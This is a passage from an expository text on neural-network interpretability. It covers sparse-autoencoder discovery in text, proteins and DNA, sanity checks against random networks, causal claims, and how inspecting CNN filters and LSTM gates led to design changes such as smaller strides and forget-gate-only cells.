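### Sparse autoencoders as instruments of exploration

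Attribution works when each input means something on its own, as a knot's volume does. It helps less with text or DNA, where meaning depends on combinations of many letters. Researchers can instead look inside the network, where they have sometimes found a single unit with a clear role, such as an LSTM memory cell that tracks whether text is inside quotation marks. Most units respond to a mixture of things, but a sparse autoencoder can split this mixture into features that are easier to name.

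HypotheSAEs, which Rajiv Movva, Kenny Peng and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses this to generate hypotheses from labelled text. The texts might be news headlines, for example, with a record of how many readers clicked on each. The method has three steps:

1. Convert each text into a list of numbers with an existing language model, and train a sparse autoencoder on these lists.
2. Select the few features that best predict the label.
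3. Show another language model texts on which a feature is strong and texts on which it is absent, and have it describe the difference in words.

If a feature is active on "You won't believe what this teacher did" and "What happened next surprised everyone", its description might be "withholds the outcome of the story". The hypothesis is then that such headlines get more clicks. A researcher can test this without the autoencoder by having people or a language model mark which headlines in a new set fit the description, then comparing clicks between those that fit and those that don't.

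Movva and colleagues checked their hypotheses on held-back texts in this way, and many of the hypotheses still predicted the label. This check rules out descriptions that fit only the texts used to find them. It doesn't show that the hypotheses hold for another publisher's headlines, or that withholding the outcome causes people to click. An editor could test the causal claim by showing two versions of the same headline to randomly chosen readers.

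Some language models are trained on sequences of amino acids or DNA letters instead of text. Protein language models learn by predicting missing amino acids. Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on one of them, ESM-2, and found features that matched binding sites and other parts of proteins that biologists had already catalogued. These matches are rediscoveries, but the features may also help find gaps in the catalogue. When a feature is active on a protein whose entry doesn't list the matching part, either the feature is wrong or the entry is incomplete. In one such case, a second database independently confirmed that the protein had the missing part, though this means another group had already recorded it.

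The Arc Institute and its collaborators did similar work in 2025 with Evo 2, a model trained on the DNA of many species. Some features marked the boundaries of the stretches of DNA that code for proteins. Another was active on viral DNA that had become part of bacterial genomes. It was also active on short sequences that bacteria copy from viruses and keep as a defence, so it seems to represent something more general than one known viral sequence. These findings, too, agreed with existing knowledge, which shows that the method can recover real structure. That is a reason to take unfamiliar features seriously, but each one still needs its own test.

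In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente said they had found a new class of biomarkers, or measurable signs in the body, for Alzheimer's disease. They had examined a model that detects the disease from fragments of DNA in the blood, and concluded that it relied heavily on the fragments' lengths. According to the companies, a simple classifier based on those lengths also worked on a separate group of patients. This is a stronger check than testing on held-back data from the same patients, but laboratory work is still needed to explain why the disease would change the lengths.

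## How can a discovery be told from an artefact?

Many methods return a pattern whether or not one exists. K-means clustering, for example, divides even pure noise into as many groups as the user requests. Allen and colleagues call validating such results one of the grand challenges of the field, and write that most people skip it.

Suppose a model predicts a disease from the activity of thousands of genes, and an attribution method gives gene A the highest score. The method might have given gene A a high score even if the model had learned nothing. An equally accurate model might depend on gene B instead. Or gene A might really be more active in sick people without causing the disease, perhaps because of a drug they take.

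### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

An explanation of a model should change when the model does. In the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the same holds for image networks. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and drew a new saliency map after each layer.

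When parts of the network were randomised, plain gradient maps changed, as they should, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same however much was random. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. A neat outline of a bird can therefore look like a good explanation while showing nothing about what the network learned.

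Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and the other, integrated gradients, adds up gradients over faded versions of the image before multiplying. The bird stayed visible in both after several layers had become random, but the positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals. The outline survives because of the multiplication. If the background of a handwritten digit has the value zero, its score is zero whatever the gradient, so the digit stands out even when the network is random. In some simple networks, one variant of LRP amounts to the same multiplication, so it is worth confirming LRP maps by editing the photos, as the researchers who found the horse tag did.

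Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit for these networks.

A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the outcome of the random-weight test depends on the images. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for a random network looked different. Researchers should therefore run the test on images like their own before relying on a saliency method.

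Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on language models from the Pythia family and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers measured how well a language model could use the description to tell which words in sample texts activated the feature. In the larger models, the descriptions often worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained originals.

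An autoencoder can find an easily named "Tuesday" feature even in a random network, because the network still starts from the same numbers whenever it receives that word. When Heap and colleagues gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. The scores also did not reflect a difference between the trained and random models. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of words, while those in the random copies were usually active on only one word or a few. An easily named feature is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a concept, especially if the name describes a single word.

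In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known features so that they could count how many an autoencoder recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Yet all four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, because they found the common features and missed the rare ones.

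Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some parts of the autoencoders at or near their random starting values. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model, compared with 0.72. The other parts of the restricted versions did learn, but the results mean that a high score on these tests doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

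### The dead salmon test

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photos of people in social situations and reportedly asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 regions and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, about 500 would seem active by chance.

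*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that a network with random weights can produce false findings, as a dead salmon did in a brain-imaging study. It reports an experiment on BERT, an early language model from Google, with its weights randomised, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of the network's activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this with some success. Correcting for the number of tests removes such weak correlations. The harder cases are effects that are well above chance but just as strong in a random network.

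The paper therefore asks researchers to compare each finding with null models, which are versions of the system that lack whatever the finding is supposed to explain. A researcher can randomise all the weights or only one block of layers, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained copy. The test has three steps:

1. Calculate a score for the real network, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Make B null models at random and repeat the whole analysis on each.
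3. Count how many null models score at least as high as the real network.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

The added 1 counts the real network among the candidates. If the real network were no different from 20 random ones, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of coming first. With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(B + 1). For B = 20, this is about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random network does as well as the real one, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. For B = 100, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0099.

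*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes of trained BERT, comparing them with probes of 100 random networks. Probes that classify reviews as positive or negative did better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes of random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did better than those of random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers may still hold the information, because much of it is already in the numbers that represent each word and survives a pass through random layers.

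In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The null models kept the trained word representations and randomised only the layers after them, so the comparison measured what those layers add. The word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and by the final layers the trained network was clearly better than the random ones. The trained network had learned some geography beyond what the word representations contained, but less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

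The paper calls passing such a test a low bar, and exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses. For example, the mathematicians who studied knots didn't need a p-value for their attribution scores, because they later proved a theorem.

### When several models fit equally well

Suppose genes A and B are almost always equally active, and a model predicts the severity of a disease as a weighted sum of the two. For a patient with activity 2.0 in gene A and 2.1 in gene B, three sets of weights give nearly the same prediction:

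| Weights on A and B | Prediction | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Prediction with A set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 2.10 | 0 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

With weights w and 1 − w, the prediction is B + w(A − B). Changing w between 0 and 1 can't move the prediction by more than the difference between the two genes, here 0.1, so you can't tell from a test score which weights are right. Each row correctly describes one model, but a biologist who trained only the first model would report gene A, and one who trained only the second would report gene B. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

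The training method often determines how weight is divided between correlated variables, for reasons unrelated to biology. A penalty on the squares of the weights favours weights of 0.5 and 0.5 over 1 and 0, because 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 while 1² + 0² = 1. The Lasso, a popular method for selecting variables, instead penalises the absolute values of the weights, which add up to 1 in both cases. Small accidents in the data then determine the weights, and Allen and colleagues note that the Lasso tends to keep only one of a group of correlated variables.

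Refitting the model on random subsets of the data can expose the ambiguity, but it can also lead a researcher to discard both genes. If the Lasso picks gene A in 52 of 100 refits and gene B in the other 48, neither gene meets a threshold of 80 refits, even if both matter. It would be better to report that the data can't separate the two genes and look for patients in whom their activity differs. For a patient with activity 2.0 in gene A and 0 in gene B, the three models predict 2, 0 and 1.

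Several explanations can also fit a single network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies an input of 0 or 1 to two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off one unit doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input. A researcher could therefore explain the output by either unit alone. Preferring the simpler explanation wouldn't help, since the two are equally simple.

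Forcing a unit on helps separate the possible explanations. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets the first unit to 1, the output becomes 1, so the second unit can't be the only one that matters. Doing the same with the second unit shows that both can affect the output. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the explanations.

### From association to cause

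The link between asthma and a lower death rate from pneumonia was real, and many different models would have found it, but asthma didn't protect anyone. Shen is sceptical of making scientific discoveries by interpreting deep networks, partly because interpreting a network that has learned shortcuts reveals only those shortcuts. He prefers the older practice of writing competing hypotheses as models and comparing how well they fit the data. But someone has to think of the hypotheses first, and a good fit doesn't by itself separate causes from associations either.

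In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to specify the quantity they want to know, the interventions they made, and which explanations those interventions cannot distinguish. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet separates them at once.

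Joshi and colleagues take three levels of claim from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and hold that evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one. Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. At the first level, a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activity. This shows that the two are associated, but some earlier concept could be affecting both. At the second level, researchers change the activity and refusals become more common. This shows that the change affects refusal on the prompts they tested, but not that they have found the only mechanism, or that it will work against new tricks for getting round refusals. The third level is a claim about one past conversation, that the model would have refused if its activity had been different, and this is harder still to establish.

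The third level may be less of an obstacle in networks than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one change, while nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. But it is hard to know whether that change alters only the concept in question. For example, a direction that increases refusal might also make the model more polite or more cautious.

Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes". They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings, and the count depends on how one reads such verbs.

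A biologist wants to know how much the disease would change if someone reduced gene A's activity in a patient. Setting gene A to zero in the model's input only measures how much the model's prediction depends on the gene. The result would be the same whether the gene causes the disease, the disease activates the gene, or a drug activates it. To distinguish these possibilities, the biologist has to change the gene's activity in cells or animals.

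### What each check rules out

Researchers can apply four kinds of check to almost any finding. Intervention has two rows because changing a model tests different claims from changing the world.

| Check | What it can rule out | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data | A pattern peculiar to the first sample | A shortcut or mistake common to both samples |
| Refitted models | A result that depends on one sample or training run | A fault common to every refit |
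| Random controls | A result the method would also give for an untrained network or shuffled labels | Several explanations that all do better than random |
| Intervention on the model | A feature that is present but has no effect on the output | Backup pathways; whether the world works as the model does |
| Intervention in the world | An association with no causal effect | Whether the effect occurs under other conditions |

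Checking a finding on fresh data is harder than checking a prediction, because there is often no right answer to compare it with. Allen and colleagues demonstrate one way to check clusters. They form clusters in 70% of the data and train a classifier to recognise them, then cluster the other 30% separately and see whether the classifier assigns that data to the same groups. The groups matched well for 841 book chapters by four authors, described only by how often common words appeared. Two of the groups were hard to tell apart in data on gene activity from 761 patients with five types of tumour.

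Splitting the data leaves less for the discovery itself, and a different random split may give a different result. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the split many times and recording both what the method finds and how well the finding predicts the data left out. Both are needed because the same wrong variables may rank highest each time, for example if the true relationship is curved and every refit uses a straight line. Trying several kinds of model can expose this error, provided that the researcher measures variable importance the same way for all of them.

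## How did inspecting filters and gates change network designs?

A network designer can test an interpretation more directly than a biologist can. If the interpretation suggests that one part of a network is badly designed, the designer can change that part, retrain the network and compare the scores. A better score shows that the change helped, but the designer may still be wrong about why, especially after changing several parts at once.

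### Pictures from the middle of a network

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues entered a neural network in the ImageNet competition, in which models sort photos into 1,000 classes. For 16.4% of the photos, the right class was not among the network's five most probable ones. The runner-up's error rate by the same measure was 26.1%. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to know why the network did so well and how to improve it.

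The network was convolutional, meaning it slid small grids of weights, called filters, across the photo. At each position, a filter multiplied the pixels under it by its weights and added up the results. Krizhevsky's first-layer filters were 11 pixels square and moved 4 pixels at a time, a distance called the stride. The next layer applied its own filters to the first layer's output. Some layers also shrank their output by pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region.

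Anyone can display a first-layer filter as a picture, because its weights apply directly to pixels. Filters in later layers apply to the output of other filters, so Zeiler and Fergus used a "deconvnet" to trace their activity back to the photo:

1. Run a photo through the network and record where the largest value was in every pooling region.
2. Pick one active unit in a layer and set the rest of that layer to zero.
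3. Undo the pooling by putting each value back in its recorded position, with zeros around it.
4. Set any negative values to zero.
5. Apply the layer's filters in reverse, which gives an estimate of the activity in the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the result is an image.

If a pooling region held the values 1, 7, 2 and 3, for example, the network passed on only the 7. The deconvnet couldn't recover the other three values, but it put its value back where the 7 had been, which preserved the shape of the original pattern. The resulting image looked like a fragment of the photo. One unit responded strongly to nine photos that seemed to have little in common, and the deconvnet images showed that the common feature was grass in the background.

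A clear deconvnet image is not strong evidence by itself, because guided backpropagation, which also discards negative values on the backward pass, drew convincing outlines even for networks with random weights. Zeiler and Fergus checked some of their deconvnet images by sliding a grey square over the photo. The unit's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the deconvnet image.

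### Smaller filters and a shorter stride

The images revealed two problems in Krizhevsky's network. Its first-layer filters responded mostly to very fine or very coarse patterns, with few in between. The second layer showed aliasing, false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart. For example, if a photo has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, a filter that moves 4 pixels at a time lands at a slightly different point in the stripes each time. Its output repeats only every 20 pixels, so the next layer can't distinguish these stripes from ones four times as wide. Moving the filter 2 pixels at a time, a stride of 2, provides enough samples to tell them apart.

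Zeiler and Fergus therefore reduced the first-layer filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. The aliasing disappeared from the second layer. The new network had an error rate of 16.5% on the validation photos, compared with 18.1% for their copy of Krizhevsky's network.

Zeiler and Fergus also restored connections in layers 3 to 5 that Krizhevsky had left out between the two halves of his network when he split it across two graphics processors. They scaled down filters whose weights grew too large, after seeing a few filters dominate the first layer during training. They didn't report the effect of each change separately, so it's unclear from the paper how much of the 1.6-point gain came from fixing the aliasing.

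The shorter stride also gives the first layer about four times as many positions to process. Even with the smaller filters, this layer does about 60% more multiplications, and extra computation often helps. A designer might have found the same improvement by simply trying several strides. Zeiler and Fergus found another improvement by trying different layer sizes. Widening the three middle layers lowered the error to 16.0%.

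Still, the images gave them a reason to try this change before many others. In their ablations, removing two middle layers raised the copied network's error from 18.1% to 22.1%, and also removing two layers near the output raised it to 50.1%. These results show that depth matters, but they could not have suggested that the first layer's stride was too long.

### What the gates in an LSTM do

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, has parts that a designer can watch at work. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward. Each of its units has a memory cell, and gates control what enters and leaves the cell. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a signal, so 0 blocks it and 1 lets all of it through. At step t, the common version of the LSTM calculates

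iₜ = σ(Wⁱxₜ + Rⁱhₜ₋₁ + pⁱ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + bⁱ)

fₜ = σ(Wᶠxₜ + Rᶠhₜ₋₁ + pᶠ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + bᶠ)

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ tanh(Wᶜxₜ + Rᶜhₜ₋₁ + bᶜ)

oₜ = σ(Wᵒxₜ + Rᵒhₜ₋₁ + pᵒ ⊙ cₜ + bᵒ)

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ).

Here x is the input, c is the memory and h is the output. The input gate i controls how much new information enters the memory, the forget gate f controls how much of the old memory remains, and the output gate o controls how much of the memory the rest of the network receives. Training sets the weights W, R and p and the biases b. σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The terms with p are called peepholes because they let the gates respond to the memory itself.

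The forget gate's name is misleading, because a high value means the cell keeps its memory. If no new information arrives and the gate stays at f, a fraction fⁿ of the memory is left after n steps. After 50 steps, about 0.5% is left with the gate at 0.9, and about 60% with the gate at 0.99. A small difference near 1 therefore determines whether the start of a long sentence can still affect its end.

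Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber's original LSTM of 1997 had no forget gate. Schmidhuber and two colleagues added one in 2000 because, without it, the LSTM's memory may keep growing until the network breaks down. Peepholes, also added after 1997, were intended to help with precise timing. By 2015 the LSTM was widely used, but it was unclear whether it needed all these parts.

### Cells that track quotations and line lengths

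In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) examined individual memory cells in LSTMs trained to predict the next character in *War and Peace* or the source code of the Linux operating system. They coloured the text by each cell's value. One cell was active inside quotation marks. Another cell's value started high on each line and fell with every character until the line ended, which would help the network predict the line break. In the Linux code, some cells were active inside comments, and another became more active as the indentation deepened.

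The quotation cell worked across passages of about 230 characters, although training could only link characters up to 100 apart. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell learned the pattern from shorter quotations and then generalized to longer ones. They also compared the LSTM with a model given only the last 20 characters, and the LSTM was much better at predicting a closing brace when the opening one was more than 20 characters back. But they did not disable cells like the quotation cell to see whether the predictions got worse.

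They also counted how often each gate was saturated, which they defined as below 0.1 or above 0.9. Some forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so their cells could hold information for long periods. No forget gate was nearly always below 0.1. Gates in the first layer were seldom saturated, which the researchers could not explain. The 0.9 threshold also groups together forget gates that retain very different amounts of information. A gate that stays at 0.91 keeps under 1% of a memory after 50 steps, while one that stays at 0.99 keeps 60%.

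### Sorting the errors

The part of the study most relevant to design was its analysis of the LSTM's mistakes on *War and Peace*. Karpathy and colleagues counted an error whenever the network gave the correct character a probability below 50%, which happened for about 140,000 of 330,000 characters. They then removed the errors in stages with "oracles", rules that delete every error a particular improvement might have prevented.

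| Errors removed, in order | Share of all errors | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Those that a simple model of the last one to nine characters gets right | 18% | Better use of the recent text |
| Those in words that had appeared shortly before | 6% | Letting the network look back at recent text |
| Those in words that are rare in the training data | 9% | More data, or pretraining |
| Those after a space, quotation mark or line break, usually the start of a word | 37% | Training over longer stretches, or models with several levels |
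| Punctuation and everything else | 30% | None in particular |

The second row came from a recurring failure. If the network failed to predict the name "Mary" the first time, it usually failed again a few words later, with nearly the same pattern of errors, even though the first mention should have made the second easier to predict.

A much smaller LSTM, with about 50,000 parameters instead of 1.3 million, made 44,000 more errors. About 36,000 of these were in the first row, so making the network 26 times larger had mostly improved its use of the last few characters and left the other categories almost unchanged. Karpathy and colleagues took this as some evidence that designers might need new architectures and could not rely on size alone.

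The evidence for this was thin because it came from two networks trained on one novel, and a larger network can't learn rare words from a book that hardly contains them. The order of the oracles also matters, as the researchers acknowledge, because an error that fits several categories counts only in the first. Some of the improvement they credited to short-range prediction may therefore belong in other categories.

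Later developments support part of the inference. Most large language models now use the transformer, whose attention layers use earlier text directly, much as the second row's remedy proposes. But developers also made the models much larger and trained them on far more data, so their success doesn't show how well a larger LSTM with more data would have performed. The idea also predates the error analysis. Karpathy and colleagues pointed to an existing design called Memory Networks and used their analysis to estimate how many errors something like it might fix.

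### A speech network with one gate

In *Investigating Gated Recurrent Networks for Speech Synthesis*, Wu and King (2016) combined inspection with ablation and arrived at a simpler cell. Their network turned a description of a text into the acoustic measurements from which a program generates speech. They trained it on 2,400 recorded utterances by one British man. For every 5 milliseconds of speech, the network received 601 facts, such as the current phoneme (a basic speech sound) and the position within it. Three ordinary layers processed these facts and passed the results to a recurrent layer of 256 units.

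Wu and King first plotted the average value of all 256 forget gates over time. The curve peaked at the boundaries between phonemes and fell within each phoneme. They concluded that the forget gate can learn the temporal structure of speech, but added that this was unsurprising because the input already specified the boundaries. The peaks also mean that the cells kept the most memory at the boundaries, where one might expect them to clear it for the next sound.

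They then looked for a memory cell that followed the sound being generated. The 120th cell had a correlation of 0.9 with the first of the measurements describing the sound's spectrum. This was the best match among 256 cells, so some of the agreement could be luck. They didn't compare it with the best match in an untrained network.

Next came the ablations. Wu and King removed a gate by fixing its value at 1, and removed the peepholes by setting their weights to zero. They also tested the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler design from 2014 with two gates and no separate memory cell. The ablations suggested that only the forget gate was essential, so they built a cell with no other gate:

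fₜ = σ(Wᶠxₜ + Rᶠhₜ₋₁ + bᶠ)

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ) ⊙ tanh(Wᶜxₜ + Rᶜhₜ₋₁ + bᶜ)

hₜ = tanh(cₜ).

The new memory is a weighted average of the old memory and the new information, with weights f and 1 − f, where f is the value of the forget gate. If f is 0.9, the old memory is 0.5 and the new information is −0.5, the new memory is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4. The cell still limits how much new information enters, because the weight 1 − f replaces the input gate.

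The saving in parameters follows from the equations. The recurrent layer receives 512 numbers from the layer below and 256 from its own previous step. Each gate therefore needs

256 × 512 + 256 × 256 + 256 = 196,864

parameters, counting the biases but not the peepholes, and so does the tanh term that supplies new information. The full LSTM has four such blocks, plus 3 × 256 = 768 peephole weights, which makes 788,224. The simplified cell has only two blocks and no peepholes, which makes 393,728.

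The table shows the main results. Distortion measures how far the generated spectrum is from the real recording, so lower is better. The time is for generating 142 utterances. For the last column, native English speakers heard the same sentence from the full LSTM and from that row's version, and chose the more natural one. The remaining listeners had no preference.

| Version | Distortion (dB) | Parameters | Time (s) | Preferred LSTM / this version |
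|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 4.14 | 788,224 | 214 | – |
| No input gate | 4.18 | 591,104 | 180 | 46.7% / 42.3% |
| No output gate | 4.14 | 591,104 | 167 | 40.7% / 47.8% |
| No forget gate | 4.68 | 591,104 | 174 | 74.3% / 20.3% |
| No peepholes | 4.14 | 787,456 | 180 | 44.0% / 45.3% |
| GRU | 4.17 | 590,592 | 159 | 47.8% / 42.7% |
| Forget gate only | 4.19 | 393,728 | 154 | 46.5% / 45.3% |

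Only removing the forget gate made a significant difference to listeners. The simplified cell had half the parameters of the full LSTM and was 28% faster, and listeners were almost evenly divided between the two.

Wu and King also compared the simplified cell directly with the other versions and concluded that it was as good as any of them. But listeners preferred the version without peepholes to the simplified cell by 51.7% to 40.5% (p = 0.0018, below Wu and King's threshold of 0.01), which contradicts that conclusion. They ran ten comparisons, which makes a false positive more likely, but the result would still be significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction (0.05/10 = 0.005).

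Both versions had tied with the full LSTM, so a tie in such a test doesn't mean two systems sound equally good. Someone designing for a small device might still choose the simplified cell for its speed. Where sound quality matters most, dropping only the peepholes looks safer, and it provides more than half of the time saving.

### Would ablation have been enough?

The plots drew attention to the forget gate but played little part in this redesign. Wu and King used the ablation results to choose which parts to drop. The year before, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, had identified the forget gate as critical without plotting any gate's activity.

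Greff and colleagues compared the full LSTM with eight variants, each differing in one respect, on speech recognition, handwriting recognition and predicting the next notes in Bach chorales. A variant can perform badly only because its training settings don't suit it, so they tried 200 random settings for each network on each task and compared the best tenth. This took 5,400 training runs and almost 15 years of processor time. Removing the forget gate or the final tanh hurt performance on all three tasks. Removing the peepholes made no significant difference, and neither did replacing the input gate with 1 − f. These last two results already supported most of the simplifications in Wu and King's cell.

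Wu and King could remove the output gate without harm. In Greff and colleagues' experiments, however, removing either the input or the output gate hurt speech and handwriting recognition but not music. Greff and colleagues suggest that these gates matter for continuous inputs such as sound. Wu and King's results fit this explanation, since 592 of their 601 inputs were yes-or-no facts about the text.

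On another task, an LSTM did not need its forget gates. *Bridging LSTM Architecture and the Neural Dynamics during Reading* (Qian, Qiu and Huang, 2016) used an LSTM's memory to predict the brain activity of eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter novel. Removing the output gates made the predictions much worse, whereas removing the forget gates seemed to improve them. The researchers think that keeping everything in memory does little harm over a single chapter. Ablation results from one task may therefore not apply to another.

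Two years after Wu and King's study, van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018) arrived at nearly the same cell without using its plots. Their cell, JANET, presented in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Forget Gate*, also keeps only the forget gate but drops the final tanh. They started from the earlier ablations and an analysis of how training signals travel back through the network, and learned of Wu and King's study only after finishing most of their work.

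Their analysis did reveal a problem with the usual starting values. Designers often begin training with a forget-gate bias of 1, which sets the gate to about 0.73, so a cell keeps about 73% of its memory at each step. Images of handwritten digits, read one pixel at a time, often have 10 or more blank pixels in a row, and after 10 steps only about 4% of the memory is left. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby instead set the biases according to how long the network may need to remember. For these 784-pixel images, the longest-lasting cells start with their gates at about 0.9987 and keep 97% of their memory after 20 blank pixels. JANET classified 99.0% of the digits correctly, and the LSTM 98.5%. In another test, on heartbeats, JANET scored 89.4% and the LSTM 87.4%. JANET's designers still expected the LSTM to be better at predicting the next word in a text.

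Designers can also simplify gates without removing them. In *Simplified Gating in Long Short-term Memory (LSTM) Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lu and Salem (2017) reduced each gate to a bias, so its value did not depend on the input. The best accuracy in classifying film reviews was 85.5% with or without this change. On digits read pixel by pixel, the standard LSTM reached 98.6%, while the reduced version reached only 74.0% even with extra training. Long sequences seem to require gates that respond to the input. A plot of gate values might also have suggested this, but the experiment tested it directly.

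Karpathy and colleagues criticized such ablations for measuring only the effect on the overall test score. A score can show that a network needs its forget gates, but not how long their memories last or should last.

### Measuring how long a memory lasts

Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, measured exactly this. A unit whose forget gate averages f has a time scale of

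T = −1/ln f,

the number of steps in which its memory shrinks to about 37%. A gate at 0.9 has a time scale of about 9 steps, and one at 0.99 about 99.

In ordinary text, the statistical link between two words weakens with distance t roughly as t⁻ᵈ, for some constant d. This is much slower than the exponential decay of a single memory cell, but many cells with different time scales can approximate it together. Mahto and colleagues worked out which mixture is needed by solving

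t⁻ᵈ ∝ ∫ P(T) e^(−t/T) dT

for P(T), the distribution of time scales. The answer is an inverse gamma distribution, in which most units forget quickly and a few remember for a very long time.

They then measured the time scales in an LSTM trained on newspaper text and found that they roughly followed this distribution. As a control, they trained the same network on artificial text in which each word depended only on the one before. Such text requires only one time scale, and the measured values clustered tightly around a single number.

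Finally, they built the distribution into a new network by fixing the biases of the forget and input gates in its first two layers. They scored it by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On the newspaper text, perplexity fell from 61.40 to 59.69. For words that appeared fewer than 100 times in the training data, it fell by about 7%, from 2,252.50 to 2,100.89, while for the most common words it hardly changed. The theory had predicted this pattern, because rare words depend more on distant context.

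This is a better case for inspection than the speech network, because researchers could not have got the idea of a distribution of time scales from an ablation. The measurements supported the general form of the theory, but the researchers still needed trial and error to choose the distribution's shape parameter for the middle layer of the new network. A value of 1.4 best fitted the trained network, but after testing several they chose 0.56, which gave the layer more units with long memories.

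In the most recent of these redesigns, theory came first and inspection served as a check. Ohno, Kanai and Ida (2022), in *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks*, addressed the difficulty of training a forget gate to stay close to 1. The curve σ is almost flat there, so training barely moves the gate. The obvious remedy would be a curve that flattens more slowly. Ohno and colleagues proved that the opposite works better, and replaced σ(z) with

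φ(z) = σ(sinh z), where sinh z = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2.

To move an ordinary gate from 0.99 to 0.999, training has to raise z from about 4.6 to 6.9. With the new gate, z only has to rise from about 2.2 to 2.6. At any given gate value near 1, the new curve is steeper than the old one, although it flattens sooner as z grows.

The gains were consistent but small. On digits with their pixels shuffled, accuracy rose from 95.71% to 96.18%, and on small colour photos from 69.14% to 70.06%. Perplexity on newspaper text fell only from 60.22 to 60.09.

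JANET did worse than the ordinary LSTM in these experiments, with 93.85% on the shuffled digits and 60.99% on the photos. Its starting biases may largely explain this, because an LSTM with biases set by the same method scored 60.36% on the photos. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby had used that method for both networks in their main 2018 comparison, which may have made the LSTM look weaker than it was.

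Ohno and colleagues also plotted the time scales during training, on a task that required adding two numbers from a sequence of 5,000 steps. The new gates developed much longer time scales than ordinary ones, as the theory predicted. In an LSTM that started with long time scales, the ordinary gates did not change because they were on the flat part of the curve. From the scores alone, researchers could have seen that the new gate learned the task faster, but not that the old gates were stuck. Designers have since added gates to the attention layers of language models, where the same flat curve could cause a similar problem.

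## Has interpretation shaped the architecture of recent language models?

Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretation can improve network design, and their main example is Mamba, a language-model architecture from 2023. They trace its central mechanism to induction heads, components that researchers had found inside earlier models. Claims like this can mix up cases where interpretation suggested a change, explained a change that designers had already made, or supplied a test for comparing designs. A design can pass such a test even if its inventors got the idea elsewhere.

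### Attention and induction heads

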